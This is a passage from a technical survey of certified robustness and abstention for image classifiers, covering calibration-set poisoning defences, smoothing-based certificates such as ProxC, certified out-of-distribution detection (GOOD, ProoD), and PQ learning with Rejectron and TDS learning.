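The attacks so far alter only test images. An attacker with access to the calibration set could instead lower some of its scores, which would lower the threshold and make every later prediction set too small. CAS includes defences against altered calibration images and false labels.

If an attacker has altered at most k calibration examples, setting the threshold k places higher in the sorted scores restores the guarantee, however the examples were altered. This works because the attack can have moved at most k extra scores below the clean threshold. With 4,750 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is normally the 4,276th smallest score. Allowing for 50 altered examples makes it the 4,326th, or a level of about 91%.

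If the attacker can change the images only within a given radius, the score bounds may allow a smaller correction. Massena and colleagues tested a correction based on Lipschitz bounds on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.25. Protecting against changes to six calibration images left the average set size at 2.07 labels, and protecting against changes to 50 raised it to 2.19. Guarding against poisoning of a small part of the calibration set thus enlarges the prediction sets much less than guarding against an attack on every test image.

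### From a large set to a rejection

A robust set doesn't show whether the input was attacked. A set with six labels may come from an attacked stop sign or from a clean photograph that is hard for the network to classify, and an attacked image can still produce a set with one label. The guarantee is also meaningless for an out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph of lunch, because none of the possible labels is correct.

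The system needs an added rule to reject any input. For example, it could answer only when the set has one label, or only when a certificate protects the answer, as the next section describes. On ImageNet with r = 0.25, RCP1 returned at most one label for only 8.2% of images, so the first rule would reject more than 91% of ordinary inputs.

As with ordinary sets, coverage does not guarantee that the few remaining answers are accurate. If about 8% of attacked images also got a single label, all of those labels could be wrong without violating the 90% guarantee. Robust coverage also does not limit the size of the sets, so an attacker could aim for large sets instead of wrong ones and repeatedly force the car to hand over control.

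## Certificates as a rule for rejecting inputs

A robust prediction set may contain many labels, but the car has to act on one. A simpler use of certificates is to check the single label the classifier outputs. The system accepts the label if it can prove that no change to the received photograph within radius r would alter it, and otherwise rejects the photograph.

### Answering only when the label cannot change

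Suppose an attacker turns a clean photograph x into x̃, moving it by at most r. The system never sees x, but x must lie in the ball of radius r around x̃. If the system accepts x̃ only when every point in that ball gets the same label, then any label it accepts is the one x would have got. The attack can still cause a rejection.

An accepted label may still be wrong. If the classifier mislabels 5% of clean photographs, then at most 5% of all photographs can be accepted with a wrong label under attack, because the classifier already mislabeled those photographs before the attack. The error rate among accepted photographs could be higher than 5%, since the attacker may force the rejection of photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

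Randomized smoothing gives an input the label that most of its noisy copies receive. If a share p of the copies receives that label, the smoothing bound from the last section gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a sign with p = 0.9 has a radius of 0.64 and one with p = 0.6 has a radius of 0.13. If the system requires a radius of at least r = 0.25, it accepts the first sign and rejects the second.

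The second sign may be clean and correctly classified, but it might also be an attacked image whose original was on the other side of a decision boundary. The system cannot distinguish these cases, so it must reject both. It also rejects whenever its bounds are too loose to prove a label stable, even if the label is stable.

An attacker who only wants to force a handover can alter a photograph of a sign to bring it closer to a decision boundary. A change of size r shrinks the smoothing radius by at most r, so a clean photograph with a radius of at least 2r still passes after any change of that size. In this example, that requires p to be at least 0.84, whereas an unaltered image passes with 0.69.

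### Letting noisy copies vote "uncertain"

In ordinary smoothing, each noisy copy votes for a label even if the network is unsure. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, let a copy vote "uncertain" when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. Let p_A be the share of votes for the leading label, p_U the share for "uncertain" and p_B the share for the strongest other label. They define two radii:

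R₁ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(max(p_U, p_B)))

R₂ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Within R₁, the leading label stays ahead of every alternative, including "uncertain", so an attacker can force neither a wrong label nor a rejection. R₂ is meant to rule out only a confident wrong label, the more dangerous outcome for a car. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.7 for the leading label, 0.2 for "uncertain" and 0.1 for the other label, R₁ is 0.34 and R₂ is 0.64. If the uncertain copies had instead split evenly between the two labels, the ordinary radius would be 0.42.

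The proof for R₂ has a gap. It shows that the leading label and "uncertain" together keep more votes than any other label, but the smoothed classifier picks the largest single share. Suppose the regions for the leading label, "uncertain" and a wrong label lie side by side along the direction of the attack. A move of 0.6 then changes their shares to 25%, 28% and 47%, so the wrong label wins even though 0.6 is less than R₂. A stricter rule, answering only if one label gets more than half of all votes, fixes this because no wrong label can reach half within R₂.

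Däubener and colleagues set the threshold so that it lowered accuracy on validation images by at most one percentage point. In the best case on CIFAR-10, R₂ was on average 20.9% larger than the ordinary radius, while R₁ was 11.8% smaller. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, R₂ was 13.2% larger and R₁ was 1.4% smaller. Larger radii don't always mean many more certified images. With a standard smoothed network on CIFAR-10, using R₂ with entropy as the uncertainty score raised the share of images classified correctly with a radius above 0.4 only from 48.1% to 48.9%.

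### One noisy copy instead of two thousand

Computing these radii took 100,000 noisy copies per image for most of the networks, far too many for a car to run at each sign. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with ProxC (proxy certificate), a faster test with a controlled error rate. The test adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and accepts the answer if the resulting probability is above a threshold λ.

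Conformal risk control, a generalisation of split conformal prediction, sets the threshold. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if calibration image i causes an error at threshold λ, and 0 if not. Raising λ must never add errors, and the highest λ must cause none. For a target rate t, choose the smallest λ at which

(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ t.

A new exchangeable image then causes an error with probability at most t. Suppose we also knew the new image's errors, and let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which the average error over all n + 1 images is at most t. The new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its error probability at λ′ is at most t. The 1 in the formula counts the new image as an error whether or not it is one, so the chosen λ is at least λ′. Raising the threshold can't add errors, so the bound also holds at λ.

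In ProxC, the error is a false approval, meaning that the test approves an attacked image whose label differs from the clean image's label. Calibration uses clean images and needs no correct labels:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on all n calibration images. The ones it certifies can't cause a false approval, because no attack within r changes their label.
2. Add noise once to each remaining image and record the network's highest probability.
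3. Compute the stricter target t = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).
4. Choose the smallest λ for which one plus the number of recorded probabilities above λ, divided by n + 1, is at most t.

With 499 calibration images, α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target t is 2.7%. The threshold may therefore let through at most 12 uncertified calibration images.

The attacker can change only the chance that the test approves the altered image, not whether the clean image was certifiable. The smoothing bound limits how far that chance can rise. As in the proof for RCP1, the shape of the bound means that the limit also holds for the average, which can rise from t to at most α.

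Step 2 differs slightly from the published algorithm, which records the probability of the label that won the vote on the clean image. The proof doesn't cover attacks that change which label wins. Recording the highest probability of any label covers these attacks too, since no label's probability can exceed it.

The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the settings above. A vote over fifty noisy copies determines the label, and the last column includes these copies.

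| Rule | Inputs approved | Network runs to certify | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with full smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The combined rule approves more images than full smoothing because it adds false approvals: ProxC approved 2.29% of images that the full certificate had refused, which raises the total from 70.06% to 72.35%. The answers that ProxC alone approved were right 86% of the time, against 80% for full smoothing, because the test tends to approve images on which the network is confident.

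ProxC falls further behind as the radius grows. At r = 0.5 it approved 29% of inputs while full smoothing certified 55%, and at r = 0.75 it approved none. At that larger radius the target t is below 0.1%, which requires about 1,200 calibration images, but the experiments used only 200 to 500. A version with heavier calibration runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image and bounds the effect of an attack on each image separately. It still uses a single noisy copy to certify each test image, and with a vision transformer it approved 50% of inputs at r = 0.5 and 39% at r = 0.75.

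The version that requires the least computation uses no certificates. It takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, so it needs only one run, and it limits how often that copy's label is approved but differs from the clean label. On attacked CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.25, this version approved 29%, about as many as standard ProxC, but its false approval rate was higher (1.6% against 0.3%).

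The method also works for text, where the ball may not be symmetric. If an attacker can only insert words, the clean text can be reached from the input by deleting words, so the bound has to cover deletions. On news articles sorted into four topics, ProxC approved 71% with one inserted token and 24% with three, compared with 89% and 62% for the full certificate.

### What an average guarantee gives up

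Full smoothing gives each accepted photograph its own proof, apart from a small chance of sampling error. ProxC guarantees only that images that are both flipped and approved make up at most α of all images on average. If α is 5%, that entire 5% could fall on one kind of sign. An attacker who altered only that kind of sign might then succeed every time without violating the guarantee. Targeting one kind of sign gives an attacker no advantage against full smoothing.

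The experiments show some of this unevenness. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, the full certificate would have rejected 12% of the cats and deer that ProxC approved, but only 4% of the ships. False approvals also cluster just above the threshold. Separate thresholds for each class would even out the error rates across classes, but would require more calibration data.

The 5% is a share of all inputs, so it can be a larger share of the approved ones. If the system approves only 29% of inputs, as at r = 0.5, the guarantee would allow 17% of the approved answers to be flipped. In the experiment, fewer than 1% of the approved answers lacked a certificate. The false approval rate also depends on the calibration set. Over 500 random calibration sets of 200 CIFAR-10 images each, false approvals on clean images at r = 0.12 averaged 2.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With 5,000 images per set,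 the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

Running the full certificate on the images that ProxC rejects doesn't restore the stronger guarantee, because the full certificate never checks the images that ProxC approves. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large data sets. For a car at a junction, the full certificate seems the better choice if there is time to run it.

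Calibration on clean images does not by itself cover attacked ones. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict, in one pass on the image without noise, what share of noisy copies would get the leading label. They subtract a margin calibrated by the conformal ranking rule and convert the result into a radius. Certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of that of full sampling. But the proof assumes that the second network's input was drawn in the same way as the calibration images. An attacked image wasn't, and an attacker could search for one on which the second network overestimates the share. ProxC avoids this problem by defining the error from the clean image and adding fresh noise to the image it receives.

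### Certified low confidence around unfamiliar images

A stable label can still be meaningless, as when the classifier labels nearly every noisy copy of a photograph of lunch "stop". All the rules above accept that photograph. For such inputs, a useful certificate would prove that the classifier's confidence stays low, so that a confidence threshold rejects the photograph even after an attacker has altered it.

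Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtain such proofs from interval bounds. Each pixel may change by at most ε, and the method limits each layer's output in turn, as VRCP's verifiers do. For example, a unit that computes 2a − b from a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 outputs 0.7. With ε = 0.01, its highest output is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and its lowest is 0.67. Repeating this through the network gives an upper bound d_kl on the difference between any two logits z_k and z_l, and the confidence is at most the largest value over k of

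1 / Σ_l exp(−d_kl).

If no two of the forty logits can differ by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed 6.5%.

Their training method, GOOD, penalises the largest of these bounds around each training outlier, whereas outlier exposure penalises confidence only at the outlier itself. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with GOOD received a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. Its confidence was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 per pixel of that picture, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

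Some training outliers showed objects from the ten classes, and forcing low confidence around those also lowered confidence on ordinary images. A variant therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds. It classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as the network achieved with plain training. Interval training that certifies the labels of ordinary images had reached only 71.2% at a slightly smaller radius. Low confidence around outliers is easier to certify because the network can give almost the same output everywhere around them. But interval bounds loosen with every layer, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks, while deeper networks trained without it reach 95%.

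Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, remove that limit by using two networks. An ordinary classifier gives probabilities p(y | x, in) for the K labels. A small discriminator, trained with interval bounds around outliers, estimates the probability p(in | x) that the image is ordinary. Their method, ProoD, outputs

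p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) p(in | x) + (1 − p(in | x)) / K.

The second term is the same for every label, so the predicted label is always the classifier's. Since p(y | x, in) is at most 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) p(in | x). If the discriminator's output provably stays below 0.1 near the lunch photograph, then with forty signs the confidence there stays below 12.3%, whatever the attack does to the classifier's output.

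The discriminator alone is a weak detector that gives many ordinary images a low score. ProoD therefore adds a constant to the discriminator's raw output before training the classifier. For CIFAR-10 the constant was 3, which multiplies the odds of "ordinary" by about 20. Adding it improves detection of unaltered outliers but would raise the 12.3% bound to 70%.

To summarise the bounds, both papers replace each outlier's confidence with its proved maximum and compute the AUROC from those values. Meinke and colleagues compared the methods using CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, CIFAR-100 as the outliers and ε = 0.01. They retrained GOOD on the same training outliers as the other methods.

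| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked outliers | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 87.0% | 0.678 | 0.497 | 0.481 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of outlier exposure and nearly all of its ordinary detection performance. Its guaranteed AUROC of 0.461 is far better than no guarantee, but it is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.575 against flowers and 0.674 against aircraft. A working system also needs a threshold, and neither ProoD nor any rival method gave a useful guaranteed limit on the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

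Progress since then has been slow. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provides certificates for standard detectors by combining smoothing with a diffusion model that removes the noise. *HALO* (2025) trains one network for accuracy, OOD detection and resistance to attack, but reports only measured performance, which drops on larger data sets. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses the word "certificate" for a likelihood score from a diffusion model. It evaluates the score by AUROC on test data and gives no proof about altered inputs.

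ProoD does guarantee low confidence on outliers that nobody has collected, but only very far from the data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. As an image moves away from the data along a straight line, these outputs eventually grow in proportion to the distance (unless they all level off). The discriminator's raw score then falls without limit, and the confidence tends to 1/K instead of 1. This prevents the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks, but real photographs don't lie that far from the data.

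The interval bound is still valid for a new kind of photograph, but it is not guaranteed to be low. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, notes that methods trained with outliers depend heavily on the quality of those outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with small photographs as outliers. Its guaranteed AUROC for separating digits from other photographs was 0.994. For handwritten letters, which were not used in training, its AUROC was 0.990 without an attack, but the guaranteed value was only 0.033.

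## Fourth view: abstain so that arbitrary test inputs do little harm

Certificates assume that an attacker stays within a radius, but many real attackers don't. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of people who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. Natural changes can be just as large. Lung scans from 2020 showed signs of COVID-19 that appear in no scan from before 2019. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore allow any test inputs, but they let the system abstain and see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it chooses which to answer.

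The approach suits a company that labels stored photographs overnight or a website that checks each day's uploads, but not a car that must react to each sign immediately and can't wait for a batch.

### Intervals on a line

Suppose a system reduces each photograph to one number and uses that number to decide whether the photograph shows a stop sign. A photograph shows a stop sign exactly when its number is in the interval from a to b, but nobody knows a or b. The training photographs at 4, 5 and 6 show stop signs, and those at 1 and 9 do not.

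The lower end of the interval is then somewhere between 1 and 4, so a test photograph at 3 could have either label. If the system had to answer, an attacker could fill the batch with photographs at 3, and all the answers might be wrong. A system that rejects everything between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9 makes no errors. With a large training set, it also rejects few ordinary photographs, because regions without training photographs are unlikely to contain many new ordinary ones.

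Abstention alone is not enough if the training set has no stop signs. Suppose it has 10,000 photographs, all "not stop". They divide the line into 10,001 gaps, and the true interval could lie in any of them. A system that fixes its rule before seeing the test batch must either reject every gap, and so practically every new photograph, or accept some gap and risk a batch made up entirely of stop signs from that gap.

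Now suppose the system receives a batch of 10,000 test photographs. It rejects every gap that contains more than 100 of them and answers "not stop" everywhere else. The true interval lies in a single gap, so the system makes at most 100 errors, or 1% of the batch. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test photographs. An average gap contains about one in 10,000 ordinary photographs, so rejecting 99 average gaps gives a false alarm rate of about 1%. If an attacker forces the system to reject the 99 gaps where ordinary photographs are most common, the rate rises to about 5.6%.

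### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a general definition. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs, Q the distribution of the test inputs, and C a class of yes-or-no rules that includes the true rule f. The system receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. It is a PQ learner if, for every P, Q and f, the following holds with high probability once n is large enough:

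Pr(x from P is not in S) + Pr(x from Q is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first term is the false alarm rate. The second is the share of all test inputs that get a wrong answer, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be higher.

The definition does not limit the share of test inputs that the system rejects. No method could guarantee a fixed limit, because the system may have to reject every test photograph if they all show something unlike the training data. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the false alarm rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the smallest share of draws from P that one would have to replace to turn them into draws from Q. The bound holds because the system can reject a test input only if that input is a replacement or the system would have rejected the original draw. With 1% false alarms and 10% of the inputs replaced, the system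 rejects at most 11%.

This limit can be loose. Suppose 5% of the training photographs are foggy, but 25% of the winter ones are. The total variation distance is 20%, so the limit is 1% plus 20%, or 21%. But no photograph is more than five times as common in winter as in training, so the system can reject at most five times 1%, or 5%, of the winter photographs.

### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, looks for rules that fit the training data as well as the classifier does but give different answers on the test batch:

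1. Train a classifier h from C that makes no mistakes on the labelled training inputs.
2. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the whole batch, reject every input on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

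An ordinary learning program can do step 2 if it is trained on an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite label. Because of the extra copies, disagreeing with h on a single training input adds more errors than agreeing with h on every remaining test input.

The error bound follows from the stopping rule. The true rule f is in C and agrees with h on the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the remaining inputs on which any one candidate disagrees with h make up at most a share ε of the batch. For f, these inputs are the accepted errors.

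Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region contains no training inputs, and h and fewer than 1/ε other rules are enough to describe it. A region this simple that contains none of the n training inputs is unlikely to contain many new ordinary inputs, so there are unlikely to be many false alarms.

How unlikely depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, since no interval can contain two outer points without the one between them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate on a batch is at most

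(1/n) × ((2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)).

For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, setting ε to 7.6% keeps both errors and false alarms below 7.6%. Allowing 20% errors lowers the bound on false alarms to 2.9%. When the two bounds are balanced, both are of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million photographs of each kind, both fall to about 0.9%.

In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error is of order d/n, so four times the data cuts it to about a quarter. The same increase in data only halves the error in PQ learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower improvement is unavoidable for some classes, however many unlabelled test inputs the system has.

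To see why, suppose each of 100 rare kinds of photograph makes up one in 10,000 ordinary photographs, and one of these kinds is the only exception to the true rule. The test batch contains only the 100 rare kinds, in equal numbers. About 37 of them will be missing from a training set of 10,000. If the exception is among the missing kinds, the system can accept them all and be wrong on 1% of the batch, or reject them all and have a false alarm rate of 0.37%. Increasing the training set to 40,000 photographs only halves both numbers, because an attacker can then use 200 kinds that are each four times as rare.

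### An attacker who knows the classifier

PQ learning assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from some Q, but Rejectron also works against an attacker who chooses each one. After the system trains h, someone draws an ordinary test batch. The attacker sees this batch, the training data, h, the true rule and the code, and replaces as many inputs as they like with anything. Rejectron then decides which inputs to reject. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, accepted errors make up at most ε of the altered batch, and Rejectron rejects only a small share of the original inputs, subject to the same bound as before.

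Rejectron chooses which inputs to reject after it sees the test batch. An attacker can work out which inputs it will reject for any given batch, but can't stop it from responding to that batch. A classifier with a fixed rejection rule lacks this defence, so an attacker who finds one mistake that it accepts can submit the same input repeatedly. But an attacker who needs only a few mistakes can still succeed against Rejectron by staying within the error bound ε. A bound of 7.6% allows up to 760 mistakes in a batch of 10,000.

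The guarantee also holds if an attacker adds any number of correctly labeled training inputs, provided that Rejectron gives correspondingly more weight to disagreements on the training data.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem. Suppose the best rule in C is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can then guarantee to keep both the error rate and the false alarm rate below √(η/8), and that Rejectron comes close to this limit. With η = 2%, the limit is 5%. The square root arises because the product of the two rates has to be at least of the order of η. If instead each label is flipped at random with a probability known to be below one half, Rejectron is still a PQ learner, but it needs many more ordinary inputs.

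### Letters that repeat

To test the idea, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 handwritten examples of eight lowercase letters. Half of each test batch was ordinary lowercase letters. In one batch, the other half came from an attacker who found one misclassified example of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 on a scale of 256. In another batch, the other half was capital letters.

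They used a simplified form of URejectron, a version of Rejectron that needs no training labels. The full version looks for pairs of rules that agree with each other on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. The simplified version trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejects the inputs that most clearly look like test inputs. With a suitable threshold, it had few false alarms and few errors on both batches.

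The comparison was SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to reject inputs from ordinary letters alone. Its error rate was 0.8% on the capitals but 76.8% on the repeated mistakes. Each copy looked like an ordinary letter, and only the number of copies was suspicious. The attack was easy to spot in one respect, since half the batch consisted of near-copies of eight images. A more varied set of images would make the second classifier's task harder.

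### A fixed cost for each abstention

PQ learning limits errors and false alarms separately. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's model, which assigns a loss of 1 to each error and c to each rejection. Chow's rule needs the probability of each label, which can't be estimated from the training data for arbitrary test inputs. Their method, min-max abstention, instead chooses the probability of rejecting each test input to minimize the highest total loss under any rule in C that fits all the training labels.

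In the interval example with no stop signs in the training data, the true interval can lie in only one gap. Suppose six of ten test photographs lie in one gap and the other four each lie in a different gap. If each error adds 1 to the loss and each rejection adds c = 0.3, answering "not stop" for all ten could give a loss of 6, and rejecting all ten gives 3. Rejecting only the six gives 1.8, plus 1 if the interval contains one of the others, so at most 2.8. The best choice is to reject each of the six with probability 5/6 and accept the other four. The expected loss is then at most 2.5, with 1.5 from rejections and at most 1 from errors.

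This also shows why the system shouldn't reject every input whose label the training data don't determine. It would then reject all ten photographs and nearly every new ordinary photograph.

The expected cost per test input is at most

c × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The argument compares min-max abstention with a hypothetical rule that rejects exactly the inputs an attacker replaced. That rule's rejections would add c times the share replaced to its loss. On the untouched inputs, any two rules that fit the training data rarely disagree, so errors would add only a term of order d/n, even in the worst case. Min-max abstention doesn't have this information about the attack, but its worst-case loss is the lowest of all possible choices, so it is no higher than the hypothetical rule's.

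For intervals with n = 10,000, c = 0.1 and a distance of 10%, the bound is 1.6%, of which 1% accounts for rejections. If P and Q are the same, the bound is 0.6%. These bounds don't contradict the lower bound for PQ learning, because the cost model sets no separate limit on false alarms. In the case of the 100 rare kinds, P and Q hardly overlap, so the bound allows the system to reject almost the whole batch. Kalai and Kanade also cover linear regression, where the system predicts a number, and give a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

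### The cost of computation

For yes-or-no rules, both methods rely on a program that finds the rule in C with the fewest mistakes on any data set, even when no rule in C fits all the labels. Finding this rule is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Practitioners can use standard training software instead, but then the guarantees no longer hold.

A companion paper, *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), shows that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, in that an efficient method for either problem gives an efficient method for the other. Reliable learning looks for a rule that has almost no false positives on arbitrarily labelled data and, among such rules, misses about as few positives as possible.

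Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains a classifier and splits the inputs into those it labels 0 and those it labels 1. Within each part, it repeatedly trains reliable classifiers to pick out test inputs but no training inputs, and rejects the inputs they pick. The split is necessary because the classifiers may be unable to separate test inputs from training inputs without it. Suppose the classifiers are straight lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test batch also contains v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the system should reject v and −v. But any line through the origin puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no line can separate one pair from the other. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

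Reliable learning seems to be easier than learning with arbitrary noise but harder than learning from perfect labels. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "red and octagonal and not blurred", are easy to learn from perfect labels. But a PQ learner for conjunctions could also be used to learn DNFs, which are lists of conjunctions joined by "or", and researchers had been trying to find a way to learn those for decades.

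### Rejecting the whole batch

One way to reduce the computation is to accept or reject the whole test batch instead of deciding on each input. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed in 2024, the system either rejects the batch or returns a classifier that is right on all but a share ε of test inputs. It must accept if P and Q are the same. A company whose batch is rejected learns that its model no longer suits the data, but not which photographs are responsible.

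Efficient TDS learners exist for several classes if the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. Early learners compared the averages of the test features, their squares and their products with the values expected for that distribution. A few extreme inputs can make this test fail. If a feature normally has an average square of 1, and one test input in a million has the value 10,000, the average square rises to about 101 and the learner rejects the whole batch.

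In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) remove the extreme inputs instead. Their method checks whether the square of any low-degree polynomial of the features has a much higher average on the test inputs than it should. If so, it finds a threshold for that square above which nearly all the inputs are outliers, rejects those inputs and checks again. The TDS version can then accept a batch with a moderate shift, and the same procedure gives PQ learners that reject individual inputs.

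These were the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with a power of the number of features D. For halfspaces (classifiers that output "yes" on one side of a flat boundary), the running time is D raised to a power of order log(1/ε) if the training data are Gaussian and the labels are perfect. With noisy labels, the exponent is of order 1/ε⁴, or about 10,000 at ε = 0.1, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

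### A 2026 proof that the two models are equivalent

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole batch is not much easier than picking out the bad inputs, if the method has to work for every training distribution. In that setting, any efficient TDS learner, which can reject a whole batch, can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs.

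In the other direction, a system with a PQ learner can measure what share of the test batch the learner rejects. If the share is small, the system accepts the batch and answers every input. Otherwise it rejects the whole batch.

A PQ learner can be built from a TDS learner by first running the TDS learner on the batch. If it accepts, its classifier can answer every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of m test inputs from a batch of m training inputs. If m is 1,000 and replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time lowers the probability of acceptance from 99% to 49%, at least one replacement must lower it by 0.05 percentage points or more. Holding the other 999 inputs fixed turns that step into a test for single inputs, which accepts training inputs very slightly more often than test inputs.

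Klivans and colleagues combine many of these weak tests. Each input follows a branching path that depends on the test results, and the method runs the TDS learner again on the inputs that reach each branch. A branch ends for one of three reasons:

- The TDS learner accepts the inputs there, so its classifier answers them.
- Training inputs hardly ever reach the branch, so the system can reject everything there with few false alarms.
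- Test inputs hardly ever reach the branch, so any answer there causes few errors.

The equivalence means that TDS learning is as hard as reliable learning. An efficient TDS learner for conjunctions that made no assumptions about the training data would also learn DNFs. Without such assumptions, TDS learning of halfspaces to error ε would be at least as hard as learning a region with about 1/ε flat boundaries. When Klivans and colleagues wrote, no efficient method was known for even two boundaries. They left open whether the two models are also equivalent when the training distribution is known.

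They also got around the obstacle for halfspaces by letting the system request the labels of any points it chooses before it receives the test batch. For example, the boundary might pass through the origin at right angles to a unit vector w. The system requests the labels of random Gaussian points, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. With suitable scaling, the average is an estimate ŵ close to w.

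Suppose ŵ is within γ/3 of w. Then for any input x of length 1, w·x and ŵ·x differ by at most γ/3. If the system answers only when |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3, then w·x and ŵ·x have the same sign whenever it answers, so the answer is right. It also answers every input for which |w·x| is at least γ. If most training inputs are too close to the boundary, the method stretches the space so that a reasonable share of them lie further away, and learns to label those. It repeats this with the rest until at most about a fraction ε of the training inputs remains.

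This guarantee is stronger than PQ learning's, because with high probability every accepted answer is right, and the system doesn't need to see the test batch. But someone has to label the random points. If the inputs are photographs, most of those points look like noise, and a person couldn't classify them.

### What the theory leaves out

All these guarantees assume that the labelling rule stays the same. If a country changes what a road sign means, the old labels become wrong, and a learner can't detect this from unlabelled photographs. The theory also assumes that every input has a correct label. That is reasonable if the classifier only decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign, because the correct answer for a photograph of lunch is "no". It is not reasonable if the classifier must choose one of forty signs, because none of them is correct for that photograph. A classifier can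 also reject inputs from some groups more often than others, so Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using abstention as a substitute for more representative training data.

The bounds are useful only for simple classes of rules. A network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions. At a VC dimension of d = 1,000,000, Rejectron's guarantee of at most 5% errors and 5% false alarms would require about 29 billion labelled photographs and as many test photographs.

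Researchers have still tried the idea on neural networks, without the guarantees. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tested URejectron with an 18-layer network on photographs of German road signs. URejectron worked against one standard attack, but it failed to reject images with barely visible perturbations from another, which caused many errors.

### Disagreement as a test for harmful shift

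*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) identifies three practical problems with Rejectron. Rejectron handles only two labels, its artificial data set grows with the square of the number of training inputs, and nothing prevents overfitting. A large network can learn to disagree with the original classifier on almost any small batch, including an ordinary one.

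Their method, the Detectron, trains new networks to match the labels of the training data while giving the test inputs any label other than the original classifier's. It gives each test input a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the size of the batch, so that all the disagreements together count for less than one training input. This replaces copying the training data. The method trains up to five networks in turn, each to disagree with the original classifier on the test inputs where the earlier networks agreed with it.

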